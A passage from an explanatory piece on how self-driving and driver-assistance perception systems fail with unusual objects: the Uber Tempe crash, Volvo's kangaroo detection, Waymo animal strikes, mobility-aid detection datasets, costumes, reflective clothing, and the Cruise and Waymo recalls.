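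When the label changed to "other" 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer to the right of her. By the last change, back to "bicycle" 0.3 seconds later, there was no longer room to do so.

The correct label would have helped only in part, because the system's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", according to the NTSB's final report. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the system assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crossing. It could project their path from their observed speed, but only while it continued to classify them as pedestrians. Uber's test cars had already driven that route about 50,000 times. Uber's operators routinely met people crossing between junctions, and the company had trained them for it on a closed course with motorised dummies.

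The NTSB also says that the system never labelled her a pedestrian partly because there was no crossing. This is harder to follow, since the same report describes the missing goal as a limit on prediction and notes that the software could identify pedestrians. The *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how the software behaved but not what its developers trained it on, so the reason for the misclassification remains uncertain.

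### Separating the causes

The class list included "pedestrian", and most of the labelling guides above would have put her in that class. The list contributed indirectly to the collision, because a person and a bicycle moving together had to receive a single label, and Uber had attached a fixed expectation about movement to each label. A fifth label for people pushing bicycles would have helped only if the classifier had recognised them consistently and Uber had accounted for the possibility that they would cross the road. The discarded history and the missing goal resulted from Uber's choices about how to use the list, and Uber could change both without changing any of the classes.

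Uber's limits on braking were a separate choice. The system could decelerate at no more than 7 metres per second squared, and the deceleration could grow by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second, so reaching full braking took 1.4 seconds. Under those limits, braking when the emergency began, without the one-second delay, would have lowered the speed at impact from 39 mph to only about 35. The earlier wrong predictions had already removed most of the chance to avoid the crash. Uber also designed the system not to brake hard if doing so would make a collision less severe but not prevent it.

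Uber had switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes could not rank commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked, assuming ideal sensor performance. Its system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the scene on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard car either avoided it or slowed substantially. The standard driver assistance could therefore cope with this kind of pedestrian, at least under test conditions.

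The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She was streaming video on her phone throughout the trip and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. The NTSB also listed Uber's poor risk assessment as a contributing factor. About five months before the crash, the company had stopped putting a second person in each car, who might have seen the danger or reminded the operator to watch the road.

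After the crash, Uber replayed the sensor data through a newer version of the software, which kept an object's history when its label changed and allowed for people crossing between junctions. Uber reported that this version classified the woman correctly 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The new version also included other changes, so the test cannot show how much of the improvement came from better classification and how much from better use of the labels.

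## Kangaroos, moose and other regional animals

An animal detector built for one country's roads may work badly in another country. In the best-known example, David Pickett, Volvo Australia's technical manager, told the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) in June 2017 that the company's system had trouble with kangaroos. Volvo was adapting a driver aid, and it had gone to Australia because it expected kangaroos to be difficult. Writers have since wrongly retold the story as one about driverless cars meeting something their designers never expected.

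### What Volvo was testing

Large Animal Detection is part of City Safety, Volvo's emergency braking system. Volvo Cars says it can warn the driver of a large animal in certain situations and help with braking. By the time of the ABC report, it was already on sale in the 2017 S90 and XC90 to detect deer, elk, caribou and moose, according to Gizmodo Australia. The Truth About Cars' *Defiant Kangaroos Stand Firmly in Path of Soulless, Self-Driving Future* (2017) explains that a forward-facing camera matched shapes against a database of animals, while radar measured the distance.

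The kangaroo research began in 2015, when Volvo Cars sent a team to film the animals at Tidbinbilla Nature Reserve, near Canberra. Australian drivers were hitting more than 20,000 kangaroos a year, resulting in over A$75 million in insurance claims. Volvo had already studied moose, reindeer and cows in Sweden. Martin Magnusson, a Volvo safety engineer, said that kangaroos were smaller and more erratic, so the company needed to calibrate its technology on real ones. He also said that the technology was not meant to take responsibility away from drivers.

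After 18 months of study, Volvo still had no reliable way to detect kangaroos, according to the World Economic Forum's *Kangaroos are confusing self-driving cars* (2017). The system used the ground as a reference point for judging distance, and Pickett attributed the problem to the way kangaroos hop: "when it's in the air it actually looks like it's further away". When the kangaroo landed, it looked closer again.

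City Safety's ability to detect moose was also more limited than most accounts suggest. The S90 manual page *Detecting obstructions with City Safety* states that the camera needs to see the animal straight from the side, with clear body contours and a normal pattern of movement, and that the system may not detect large animals that are partly hidden, running, or seen from the front or rear. It could therefore miss a moose trotting towards the car, as well as a kangaroo moving quickly in mid-hop.

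### How the story changed

In 2017, Just Auto wrote that kangaroos befuddled Volvo's "autonomous drive prototypes", and The Drive described a critical flaw in the company's autonomous cars. *Staying safe in an uncertain world* (2020), a University of York blog post on safety assurance, said the tests began in 2017 and suggested that the Swedish designers had not necessarily anticipated kangaroos. Volvo's announcement shows that the designers had been filming kangaroos since 2015.

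The link with driverless cars had some basis. Volvo had been testing automated XC90s in Australia since late 2015, according to The Truth About Cars, and Pickett discussed the company's plans for driverless cars in the same interview. Allianz Australia's *The future is autonomous* reports that he said the kangaroo problem would not delay their arrival in Australia. VASA's *Kangaroo Confusion Blights Self-Driving Cars* (May 2018) reported that Volvo's plan for autonomous cars in 2020 was unaffected. These accounts describe a problem found during development, and none describes a driverless car hitting a kangaroo or failing to brake for one on a public road.

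### Why a hop looks like distance

Pickett's remark fits a common way of estimating distance with a single camera. The calculation below is reconstructed from his description and is not Volvo's published method.

Suppose a camera sits at height h above a flat road and sees an animal whose feet are on the ground at distance d. The line of sight to the feet slopes downwards, dropping by h over the distance d. The camera can measure this slope from how far below the horizon the feet appear in the image. Since the software knows h, it can work out the distance:

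> estimated distance = h / slope

If the animal jumps so that its feet are at height j, the line of sight to them drops by only h − j over the same distance. The slope is now (h − j)/d. Software that still assumes the feet are on the road gets:

> estimated distance = d × h / (h − j)

In effect, the software follows the line of sight past the kangaroo's feet to the place where it meets the road. For a camera 1.4 metres above the road and a kangaroo 30 metres away, the estimates are:

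| Height of feet above the road | Multiplier | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 1.00 | 30 m |
| 0.25 m | 1.22 | 37 m |
| 0.5 m | 1.56 | 47 m |
| 1.0 m | 3.50 | 105 m |

The distance estimate is correct again as soon as the kangaroo's feet touch the road. FleetOwner's *Kangaroos, road chaos challenge driverless technology* (2017) reported that the system also underestimated the distance to a landing kangaroo. The geometry does not explain this second error, and Pickett does not mention it in his quoted remarks, where he says only that the animal looked closer after landing than it had in the air.

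The error also distorts the speed estimate. An animal falling from half a metre takes about 0.32 seconds to land. In that time the estimated distance drops from 47 metres to 30, so a kangaroo that has come no nearer appears to approach at about 190 km/h. On the way up it appears to retreat just as fast. Software that predicts an object's path from its recent positions would predict poorly from such a track, even if it had labelled the animal correctly.

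This could make a collision at highway speed more severe. Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h starts braking when it estimates that an animal in its lane is 45 metres away, and slows at 7 metres per second squared. If the animal stays on the ground, the car hits it at about 43 km/h. If the animal starts a half-metre hop just as the car reaches 45 metres, the estimate stays above 45 metres for almost half a second. By then the car is 32 metres away, and it hits the animal at about 65 km/h. The example assumes that the brakes act at once and that the animal lands where it took off.

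### What ranging sensors change

Radar and lidar do not need the ground as a reference to measure distance. A lidar unit times a pulse of light to the object and back, which takes about 200 billionths of a second for an object 30 metres away. The time is practically the same whether the kangaroo is standing or half a metre in the air. Radar also measures distance from the returning signal.

Volvo's system had radar, which makes Pickett's explanation puzzling. The software may have needed the camera to identify the animal and place it on the road before acting on a radar echo. If the camera put the kangaroo at 47 metres and the radar found something at 30, the software might have treated them as two objects. This is a guess, because Pickett did not explain in the published remarks how the system combined its sensors.

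Even with perfect distance measurements, Volvo would still have had to recognize kangaroos, which Pickett pointed out have different shapes when sitting, standing or moving. CGTN's *Kangaroos pose a unique problem to driverless cars in Australia* quotes him as saying that the team first had to identify the "roo", much as it had learned to identify people of different heights or in coats. A resting kangaroo is compact and upright, and a hopping one stretches out and leans forward, whereas a walking deer keeps roughly the same outline, with a long body on four legs.

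In a 2018 study of kangaroo detection for collision warnings, Saleh, Hossny and Nahavandi trained a neural network on depth images, in which each pixel records a distance instead of a colour. Labelled pictures of kangaroos in traffic were scarce, so they generated 17,000 synthetic depth images. The network reached an average precision of 92% on synthetic test images. This score accounts for both missed and false detections, and 100% means there were none. The result showed that simulated data could partly make up for the shortage of real pictures, but it is a weak guide to performance on a dark highway because the test images came from the same kind of simulation as the training images.

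If Volvo's class was "large animal", the kangaroo was an unseen instance of it, since the system had learned the class from moose and similar species. If Volvo meant the class to cover only animals of about a moose's size, the kangaroo belonged to no class on the list. Filming at Tidbinbilla was a sensible response in either case. The distance error needs a different remedy, because it would remain even if the camera recognised every kangaroo.

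### Animals and the cars now on sale

Volvo's manuals warn drivers not to rely on the car to detect animals. Volvo Cars' *EX60 2027 (26w17) User Manual* (2026) says that the car can identify animals as obstacles but may fail to do so because of their size or speed. It adds that cats and dogs are often too small to identify reliably. The Australian manual for the smaller EX30 gives the same warning in *Detection of surroundings and traffic*, and its list of limits does not mention kangaroos. The Australian S90 manual says in *Detection of obstacles with assistance at risk of collision* that the car can detect large animals crossing the road ahead.

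A driver in New South Wales cannot tell from these pages whether the car will brake for a kangaroo. "Large animal" might include kangaroos, but Volvo's examples elsewhere are moose, elk and horses. The lists of limits contain no detection rates. Without an independent test on kangaroos, there is no good basis for saying whether Volvo has solved the problem.

In August 2026 Volvo Cars announced a Large Animal Alert, which lets one car warn others nearby that it has detected an animal on or near the road. Autocar's *New Volvos now able to warn other cars of animals, cyclists* gives deer and sheep as examples. Volvo listed the feature for Europe, the United States and Canada, but not for Australia. The alert can give a driver more time, but only if another car has already recognised the animal.

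It is unclear whether other manufacturers have gone further. The Indian carmaker Mahindra has a driver-assistance system that detects cattle. The company has suggested adapting it to kangaroos, wombats and wallabies but has not announced a production-ready version, according to Cars24's *Mahindra's ADAS can detect cattle, could it work for kangaroos in Australia?*. In 2019, Volkswagen began developing a front-bumper device that emits a sound audible to kangaroos, as Good Good Good's *Kangaroos cause 90% of wildlife crashes in Australia* reports. Such a device can work without the car detecting anything.

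Regulation gives manufacturers little reason to add braking for animals quickly. The UN rule on emergency braking covers collisions with cars, pedestrians and bicycles, according to the Australian Department of Infrastructure. Australia already required braking for cars and pedestrians, and in late 2025 the department consulted on aligning the national rule with the UN one in *Advanced Emergency Braking for Passenger Vehicles and Light Goods Vehicles* (2025). A car could meet all three UN requirements without ever braking for a kangaroo, although insurers attribute 80 to 90% of Australian animal collisions to kangaroos.

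Road authorities can also put the detector beside the road. *Animal Warning System That May Save Lives Begins Trial on Australian Highway* (Vázquez, 2026) describes a trial on 300 metres of the Monaro Highway, between Canberra and Cooma. Software checks images from heat-sensing and optical cameras for kangaroos, deer, wombats and other wildlife, and a sign lights up when it finds one. *The Development and Performance Testing of a Large Animal Activated Roadside Monitoring* describes an earlier Queensland project that aimed to detect cassowaries, which are large flightless birds, at 200 to 300 metres in all weather and light.

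Detecting animals is easier for a roadside system than for a car. The roadside cameras are fixed, so they record the same background every day, and developers can train the system on the species that live nearby. It also needs only one animal class, because its sign shows drivers the same warning for a wombat as for a deer. Operators of driverless cars could also keep them off roads where these animals are found.

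### Two collisions in San Francisco

Driverless taxis operate mainly in cities, where the animals they encounter are mostly pets. On 27 October 2025, a Waymo car in San Francisco's Mission District ran over and killed KitKat, a cat that lived at a corner shop. Waymo said the car had stopped to pick up passengers and that the cat darted underneath as it pulled away. Security footage that emerged later showed a woman crouching beside the stationary car, apparently trying to coax the cat out, before the car drove off. On 30 November, another Waymo car in the city hit a small unleashed dog.

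Neither animal was a new type of object. Cats and dogs are among the most photographed animals in the world, and any developer of a city taxi would expect them, so a missing object class is an unlikely explanation.

Sensors on a car's roof and sides have a poor view of the space beneath it, which probably contributed to the cat's death. But the cat had to cross an area the sensors could see to get there. The system may have failed to detect it, lost track of it once it was out of view, or tracked it and moved off anyway. The footage doesn't show which. The crouching woman was also a reason to wait, whatever the system knew about the cat. A human driver who saw someone peering under the car would probably have got out to look.

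Even less is known about the dog. Waymo confirmed that its car had made contact with the animal, but did not say whether the system had detected it or tried to brake. A car may not have enough room to stop for a dog that runs out from between parked cars, even if the system detects it at once. The cause remains unknown in both cases, though a timeline like the one the NTSB published for Tempe would probably establish it.

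### Why "animal" is too coarse

If engineers added animals to the sample pedestrian requirement, the system would also have to report every animal within 50 metres of the car's path. Taken literally, this would include the insects that worried the UN drafters. Even without insects, the class would contain animals that differ in the harm a collision would do, how they move and how the car should respond. The table gives illustrative judgements for four of them.

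| Animal | Danger to people in the car | Likely movement | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moose | High, because the body can come through the windscreen or crush the roof | Stands or walks, sometimes runs | Brake hard and early |
| Kangaroo | Moderate, and higher if the driver swerves | Hops and changes direction suddenly | Brake and stay in the lane |
| Dog | Low | Runs, may turn back, and a person may follow | Brake if traffic behind allows, and watch for the owner |
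| Squirrel | Very low | Darts and reverses | Slow gently, with no emergency stop |

The response to the kangaroo follows advice from Australia's National Roads and Motorists' Association, quoted by the World Economic Forum, that drivers should brake for an animal but not swerve. An emergency stop for a squirrel could cause a worse accident than it prevented if another car was close behind. A system that classified both squirrels and moose only as "animals" would have to either brake hard for squirrels or brake too gently for moose.

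Volvo's software treats different classes of objects differently. According to Volvo Cars, braking for large animals is less effective at low speeds, while braking for pedestrians and cyclists switches off above 80 km/h. These settings suit moose on country roads and people in towns, but they would suit a dog in a city street less well, even if the system could detect it.

Specifying animals by measurable size would be an improvement. A requirement to report anything alive and more than half a metre tall would cover moose, kangaroos and large dogs without naming any species, and it would apply from the first day in a new country. A limit on position error would also help. With a 10% limit, testers would reject a system that placed a hopping kangaroo 56% too far away, even if it had labelled the animal correctly.

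An animal's size is not enough to predict how it will move. A calf and a kangaroo may be equally tall, but only the kangaroo is likely to cover several metres in one bound. In *Detecting obstacles with City Safety*, the manual for Volvo's XC40 requires "normal movements for that animal", which presupposes some knowledge of the species. A workable specification would probably need a general requirement based on size, plus finer classes for the animals common in each region where the cars drive.

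The law may divide animals in yet another way. Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988 requires drivers to stop after an accident that injures an animal, but defines "animal" here as only horses, cattle, asses, mules, sheep, pigs, goats and dogs. A car built to follow that rule would have to distinguish a dog from a cat of the same size, although it should try to avoid hitting either.

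## Wheelchair users, costumes and other atypical human forms

Every perception system has a class for people, which includes a person in a wheelchair or a dinosaur costume, whereas a kangaroo may not fit any class on the list. A car can still fail to detect such a person, or detect them but predict the wrong movement. In Tempe, the Uber system detected the woman pushing a bicycle but predicted that she would continue along a lane.

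Missed detections and wrong predictions of movement need different remedies. *Disability, Bias, and AI* (Whittaker, Alper and colleagues, 2019) warns that a person who doesn't "look like a pedestrian" when crossing the street risks being killed. Better sensors and more varied training images reduce missed detections. But someone can look exactly like a pedestrian, or like a typical wheelchair user, and still move in a way that the software that predicts movement gets wrong. More images may do nothing to correct that error.

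### A wheelchair that moves backwards

Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Canada, describes a friend called Adam in *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!* (2017). Adam has cerebral palsy and propels his wheelchair backwards with his feet. He travels faster than most pedestrians, cranes his neck to see behind him and sometimes follows what looks like an erratic path. At intersections, a well-meaning stranger may grab the chair, turn it round and push him back to the pavement. The stranger sees Adam clearly but misunderstands what he is doing. Treviranus predicted that machines were unlikely to understand him any better, but the article reports no test of this.

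Moura (2022), in *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles*, retells a story in which a researcher showed a model images of a friend who moves backwards in her wheelchair. The model did not recognise her as a person and indicated that the car should proceed through the intersection, which would have meant hitting her. Moura cites a 2018 blog post by Treviranus and calls the evidence anecdotal. The account does not identify the model, give the number of images or compare the result with one for a wheelchair user facing forwards. An earlier article, from 2017, describes the friend as a man. No real car was involved, so the story justifies a proper test but cannot show how often cars make this mistake.

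In Moura's account, the model failed to detect a person. A wrong prediction about movement could have led to the same decision. Suppose a woman in a wheelchair is waiting at the kerb with her back to the road, and the software predicts that wheelchair users will move in the direction they face. A car 40 metres away at 50 km/h will reach her in about 2.9 seconds. If she sets off backwards at 1.5 metres per second, she will by then be 4.3 metres into the road. The software will have predicted a position 4.3 metres from the kerb in the opposite direction, an error of 8.6 metres, even though it correctly labelled her as a wheelchair user throughout.

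Adding more recordings of wheelchair users to the training data would not necessarily help a network anticipate one who travels backwards. Suppose that one in 500 of the wheelchair users in the data travels backwards, and that the network has to predict the direction from a single image in which forward and backward travel look the same. The usual training penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the true direction, and its average is lowest when the network gives backward travel a probability of 0.002. Ten times as many recordings with the same proportion would produce the same answer. Treviranus blames the practice of "cleaning" data, in which analysts discard unusual cases as noise, but in this example the network would treat backward travel as very unlikely even if nobody discarded anything.

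The woman's own movement is better evidence of where she will go than the habits of other wheelchair users. After half a second she has travelled 75 centimetres, which lidar can measure, and the path predicted from that movement would lead into the road. Until she moves, the car can use only her posture and the turn of her head, so a cautious system would allow for both directions.

### What the mobility-aid datasets measure

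*Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (Ni, Kühnel and Jiang, 2025) cites an estimate that wheelchair users' mortality rate in car-related accidents is 36% higher than that of standing pedestrians. The available datasets mostly test whether software can detect people with mobility aids and identify the aid, not whether it can predict where they will go.

The most detailed results come from *PMMA*, the Polytechnique Montréal Mobility Aids dataset. It contains over 28,000 labelled images from 35 minutes of footage of volunteers in a university car park. Seven detectors were trained on it to distinguish nine categories. When one person pushes another in a wheelchair, the pusher, the seated person and the pair each count as a separate category. The table gives the detectors' lowest and highest scores for mean average precision, which takes account of missed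 detections, false detections and how closely the boxes fit.

| Category | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian without an aid | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| Person with a cane | 4.7% | 14.0% |
| Person alone in a wheelchair | 34.9% | 72.2% |
| Person walking with a walker | 8.4% | 52.2% |
| Person resting with a walker | 37.6% | 53.9% |
| Person pushing an empty wheelchair | 12.7% | 44.2% |
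| Person pushing an occupied wheelchair, as a pair | 42.2% | 74.4% |
| The pusher only | 26.3% | 59.9% |
| The seated person only | 35.9% | 70.8% |

Cane users were the hardest category for every detector except DINO, which did slightly worse on people walking with a walker. A cane is thin, and the detectors often confused people carrying one with pedestrians without a mobility aid. They also confused wheelchair users with walker users. Average scores across all nine categories ranged from 27.8% for DINO to 49.5% for YOLOX, with Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR close to YOLOX.

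People in wheelchairs scored higher than people simply walking, probably because these scores penalise a wrong category as well as a missed person. If a detector reports a cane user as an ordinary pedestrian, the scoring counts both a missed cane user and a false pedestrian. The same report would meet the sample pedestrian requirement. A score of 14% therefore does not mean that a car would fail to see six out of seven people with canes. The confusion could still matter for prediction, since someone with a cane may need longer to cross.

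The researchers also combined the five best detectors with three trackers, programs that link detections of the same person from one image to the next. In one test video, the annotators had marked 35 tracks, but the combinations produced between 407 and 1,543. Each time a tracker starts a new track for the same person, it discards the record of how that person was moving, as happened in Tempe. The other test video had 17 real tracks, and the best combination produced 34. That video was probably easier, because it came from the same recording as more than 13,000 of the training images.

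The car park was an easy test in several ways. The camera stood on a four-metre pole, so it looked down over obstacles that would hide a seated person from a car. All the filming took place on one day, in partly cloudy weather. The volunteers were graduate students who shared three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes. None of them was a real user of mobility aids, and a student acting with a walker may not move like someone who depends on one. The results are good evidence that standard detectors struggle to tell mobility aids apart even in fair conditions, but they don't measure how often a car on a road would miss somebody.

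*Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, November 2026) tested how well four models distinguish manual wheelchairs from powered ones. The models learned from 4,362 images, and the researchers collected another 467 photographs solely for evaluation. On the 194 photographs in the final test, the best model was right 92.1% of the time and the weakest 75.6%. Always answering "manual" would have scored 75.8%, because 147 of those photographs showed manual chairs. Every model was worse at recognising powered chairs than manual ones. When the best model skipped the 30% of photographs it was least confident about, its accuracy on the rest rose to 98%. Heavy blurring sharply reduced its performance.

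Ahmed and colleagues want a driverless taxi to recognise what kind of wheelchair is approaching so that it can prepare for boarding. Every photograph in their benchmark contains a wheelchair, so it cannot test whether a car would notice one on the road. The benchmark is more useful as a warning that labels can be ambiguous. The researchers removed 75 *PMMA* images because their own annotators had judged the chairs to be powered, while *PMMA* describes its wheelchair users as "self-propelled". That could mean that people turn the wheels by hand, or only that nobody is pushing them.

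The thermal-camera detector developed by Ni and colleagues scored much higher than any detector tested on *PMMA*. The researchers recorded 11,196 images at a road intersection, in all four seasons and from dawn to night, and labelled 12 classes, including people with wheelchairs, crutches, white canes, luggage and bicycles. The detector's average precision was 89.1% overall but 71.5% for small objects, which on a road would include people far away. The researchers published no scores for individual classes, and most of the people in the images had no mobility restriction, so the overall figure could be high even if the detector did poorly on rare aids.

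In one study, pole-mounted cameras controlled a traffic light and kept it green longer when someone needed more time to cross. Giving 95% of people with walking impairments enough time took 5.8 seconds more than the general population needed. For visually impaired people, the difference was 7.9 seconds. A car could use the same information to predict when its lane will be clear. If its software applied an ordinary walking pace to everybody, the predicted time would be too early for people who cross more slowly.

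Occasional missed detections also affected the traffic light. If the system ended the extra green time after a single image with no detection, people got enough time in only 32% of cases. Waiting for two such images in a row raised this to 95%. Each camera delivered an image about every 0.36 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels five metres in that time. Cars therefore need faster processing than this system had, and software that keeps track of a person the detector briefly misses.

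Moura argues that such failures come from design decisions, rather than from some people being harder to recognise. The second half of that claim is too strong, because a cane occupies very few pixels. Yet engineers choose the camera, the classes and the training images, and those choices determine how much a thin cane matters. Moura wants datasets to include a wide range of disabled people but warns that collecting more data about them exposes them to surveillance and discrimination. The makers of these datasets faced the same conflict. Ni and colleagues chose thermal images partly because faces are hard to make out in them. Ahmed and colleagues blurred faces and rejected 116 candidate photographs because they showed children. This protected the children's privacy but left the benchmark poorly suited to testing on young wheelchair users.

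### Costumes

Companies have described their work on costumes mainly in blog posts. In October 2015 Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, invited employees' children in Halloween costumes to spend time around its parked cars. According to Waymo's *Making sure our software won’t get spooked by vampires* (2015), this gave the sensors and software extra practice at recognising children of all shapes and sizes. The post explains that the cars drive more cautiously near children, who may dart into the road and are easily hidden by parked cars.

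IndustryWeek's *Google's Self-Driving Cars Learn to Behave Around Children* (2015) describes costumes that included a Minecraft character made of painted cardboard boxes and something resembling the planet Jupiter with legs. A Google spokesman told the magazine that the car classified each object as a pedestrian, cycle, vehicle or other object. It then used the class, along with speed, direction and erratic movements, to predict what the object would do. The car had no separate class for children, so its extra caution around them must have depended on another judgement, perhaps about size. An inflatable costume could make a child as tall as an adult, so a judgement based on height could fail.

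Google did not publish detection rates from the exercise. Images of children standing around a parked car can be used for training, but they do not show whether a moving car would brake for them. Korosec (2015) reported in *Google’s Self-Driving Cars Are Learning How to Act Around Kids* that the project's cars were by then also driving 10,000 to 15,000 miles a week on public streets. Even at that rate, they would meet few people in costume except at Halloween, which is a good reason to stage the encounters.

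In a Halloween post from 2019, Waymo showed video of people in inflatable dinosaur costumes in Arizona. The company wrote that when its cars meet something like a group of dinosaurs dancing on a corner, the system "recognizes there is something strange going on" and proceeds more cautiously. To do this, the car needs to detect that something is there and that it is unlike what the system usually sees, but it does not need a class called "dinosaur" or certainty that there are people inside the costumes.

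This is a sensible way to handle costumes, but it works only if the person looks or behaves strangely. The woman waiting at the kerb looks like any other wheelchair user until she sets off backwards. A car that slowed for every unfamiliar figure would also travel slowly on Halloween. Waymo did not explain how its system measures strangeness or how often it slows unnecessarily. In the same post, the company promised that trained drivers would be extra vigilant that week, so the software was not the only safeguard.

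### Reflective clothing

Dinosaur costumes are rare, but road workers and police officers wear reflective clothing every day so that drivers can see them. In January 2025 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by American insurers, published a test of how automatic emergency braking responds to such clothing. Its researchers drove a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester at 25 mph towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the road in the dark. Between runs, they varied the street lighting and dressed the dummy in black, white or reflective clothing.

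The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of the runs and the Mazda in 88%, while the Forester avoided it in all but one run. These percentages cover every outfit, so clothing was not the only cause of the collisions. But the Honda and the Mazda generally slowed less when the dummy wore reflective material than when it wore plain black clothing.

Reflective strips lit by the headlights may have broken up the outline of a body, leaving the camera with a few separate patches of light. The test measured braking, so it cannot show whether the software missed the dummy, misclassified it or dismissed the reflections as harmless. The Forester's result suggests that the problem can be solved with equipment already on sale. All three systems were driver aids, and a driverless car with lidar would have had other evidence that something was in the road.

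A person in a reflective jacket is plainly a pedestrian, so for the Honda and the Mazda this was an unseen, or at least poorly learned, instance of that category. It is more worrying than a costume because reflective clothing is standard equipment for people who work among moving cars. Whittaker and colleagues use the term "reverse Turing test" for situations in which people must adjust their appearance or behaviour before a machine will classify them as human. Pedestrians at night could face conflicting demands if reflective clothing makes them easier for human drivers to see but harder for some braking systems to recognise.

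### When the class is in doubt

A wheelchair user, a child dressed as a planet and a road worker are all clearly people. It is less obvious which class applies in the four cases below, but the car must also determine how carefully to drive, which is often easier than choosing a class.

| Case | Is the class in doubt? | Is the required caution in doubt? |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility scooter on the road | Yes, between pedestrian and rider | Hardly |
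| Child in a toy car | Yes, between pedestrian and vehicle occupant | No |
| Person lying in the road | Only under some definitions | No |
| Street performer posing as a statue | No, but the sensors may not reveal the answer | Slightly |

Someone on a mobility scooter is a rider, because they sit on a motorised vehicle and steer it. They may also be using it in place of walking, as another person uses a wheelchair, which is a reason to count them as a pedestrian. Either class could mislead the prediction software, because a pedestrian in the road is usually crossing it, whereas a scooter may continue along the lane, and most riders go considerably faster than a scooter. It is still fairly clear that the car should treat the scooter's user as a slow, unprotected person, measure the scooter's speed and leave plenty of room when passing.

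Czarnecki and Salay's definition of a pedestrian excludes vehicle occupants, so it might not cover a child pedalling a toy car along the pavement. Counting the toy as a vehicle would be a poor choice, because software that predicts vehicles will keep to their lanes, or stay still when parked, would be ill prepared for a toy car rolling off the kerb. However annotators label the child, an automated car should drive at least as cautiously as it would near a child on foot.

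A person lying in the road is a pedestrian under Czarnecki and Salay's definition, which does not mention posture. The DARS definition requires a person to be on foot, so it excludes them if read literally, though its drafters presumably did not intend this. The greater danger is that the system will not detect a person. SMIRK's operational design domain required pedestrians to be upright, and a low shape on the tarmac may resemble a bag or cardboard that a car could safely drive over. The car has to stop, and it should also expect other people to run into the road to help.

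The street performer is certainly a live person, so the class is not undecided in Waismann's sense, but an annotator may be unable to identify it. Annotators following Waymo's labelling guide leave statues unlabelled, and one image of a motionless figure painted silver may not be enough to tell whether it is a statue or a person. A longer recording might settle the matter by showing the performer blink or bow. Until then, it is safer to treat the figure as a person, since the car is only slightly delayed if the figure turns out to be a statue. A permanent statue close to the kerb would cause this delay every time a car passed, but the operator could mark the statue on the car's map.

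## Familiar vehicles in unfamiliar configurations

Engineers rarely disagree about what counts as a vehicle. Buses and trucks appear in every large driving dataset, and Argoverse 2 has separate classes for school buses and articulated buses. But an automated driving system uses an object's class to make assumptions about what its sensors have not measured, and these can be false for a vehicle in an unusual arrangement or state.

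| Usual assumption about a vehicle | Exception |
|---|---|
| A part that goes out of sight keeps moving as before | A long bus that slows down while its front is hidden |
| It moves in the direction its body points | A pickup towed at an angle |
| It stands on its wheels | A truck lying on its side |
| Traffic may pass it once it has stopped | A school bus with its red lights flashing |

### A bus with its front hidden

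On 23 March 2023, a driverless car ran into the back of a San Francisco city bus. The car belonged to Cruise, the driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors. The bus was articulated, meaning that a flexible joint connected its front and rear sections. Cruise reported the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States. The recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), sets out this sequence:

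1. The bus pulled out of a stop ahead of the car, and the system perceived both sections.
2. As the bus entered the car's lane, its rear section blocked the car's view of the front section.
3. Within a few seconds, the bus began to slow down.
4. The system inferred that the hidden front was still moving forward with the traffic and that the rear would follow it.
5. The car began braking too late to avoid the bus.

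According to Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*, the car hit the bus at about 10 mph, which damaged the car's front fender but injured nobody. Cruise called the bus's behaviour "reasonable and predictable".

Relying on such a prediction can quickly leave the car too little room to stop. Suppose the car is 10 metres behind the bus, both are travelling at 8 metres per second (18 mph), and the bus starts to brake at 2 metres per second squared. A prediction that the bus will hold its speed is wrong about its position by 4 metres after two seconds and by 16 metres after four. If the car relies on that prediction for three seconds and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it hits the bus at a relative speed of about 11 mph. If it brakes one second sooner, it stays more than 4 metres behind the bus.

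Cruise's system correctly recognised that the bus could bend, so it predicted the rear section's path from the front section's, even though the front was no longer in view. Software with a cruder classification, which treated the visible rear as an ordinary vehicle, would probably have detected the rear slowing and braked earlier, which might have prevented the crash.

Cruise updated its software two days after the crash and filed a recall covering 300 vehicles. It considered the problem exceptionally rare because its cars met such buses every day and had driven over a million driverless miles without a similar collision. That record is weaker evidence than the total mileage suggests, because the fault had entered the software on 12 January, only ten weeks before the crash, and miles driven with earlier releases could not have revealed it. Cruise's simulations are better evidence, because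 a similar crash was very unlikely in them even under nearly the same conditions.

### A pickup towed at an angle

On 11 December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck a few minutes apart while a tow truck was pulling it backwards. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the tow truck was driving straight along a center turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the travel lane on its right. The first Waymo car approached from behind in that lane and struck the pickup with its front left side. Both collisions happened at low relative speed. Neither car had passengers, and nobody was hurt.

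Waymo blamed a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the tow truck and the pickup in *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), meaning that the two vehicles' bodies kept pointing in different directions. An ordinary trailer sits at an angle to the vehicle pulling it on a bend, then straightens out. This pickup stayed at an angle on a straight road. It was being towed backwards, so its steerable front wheels were at the rear, and they were turned to one side. Wheels roll in the direction they point, so the pickup settled with those wheels pointing down the road and its body at an angle.

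Software that predicts motion could go wrong here in two ways. It might assume that a vehicle moves along the line of its body, in which case:

> sideways error = distance travelled × sin(angle between body and direction of travel)

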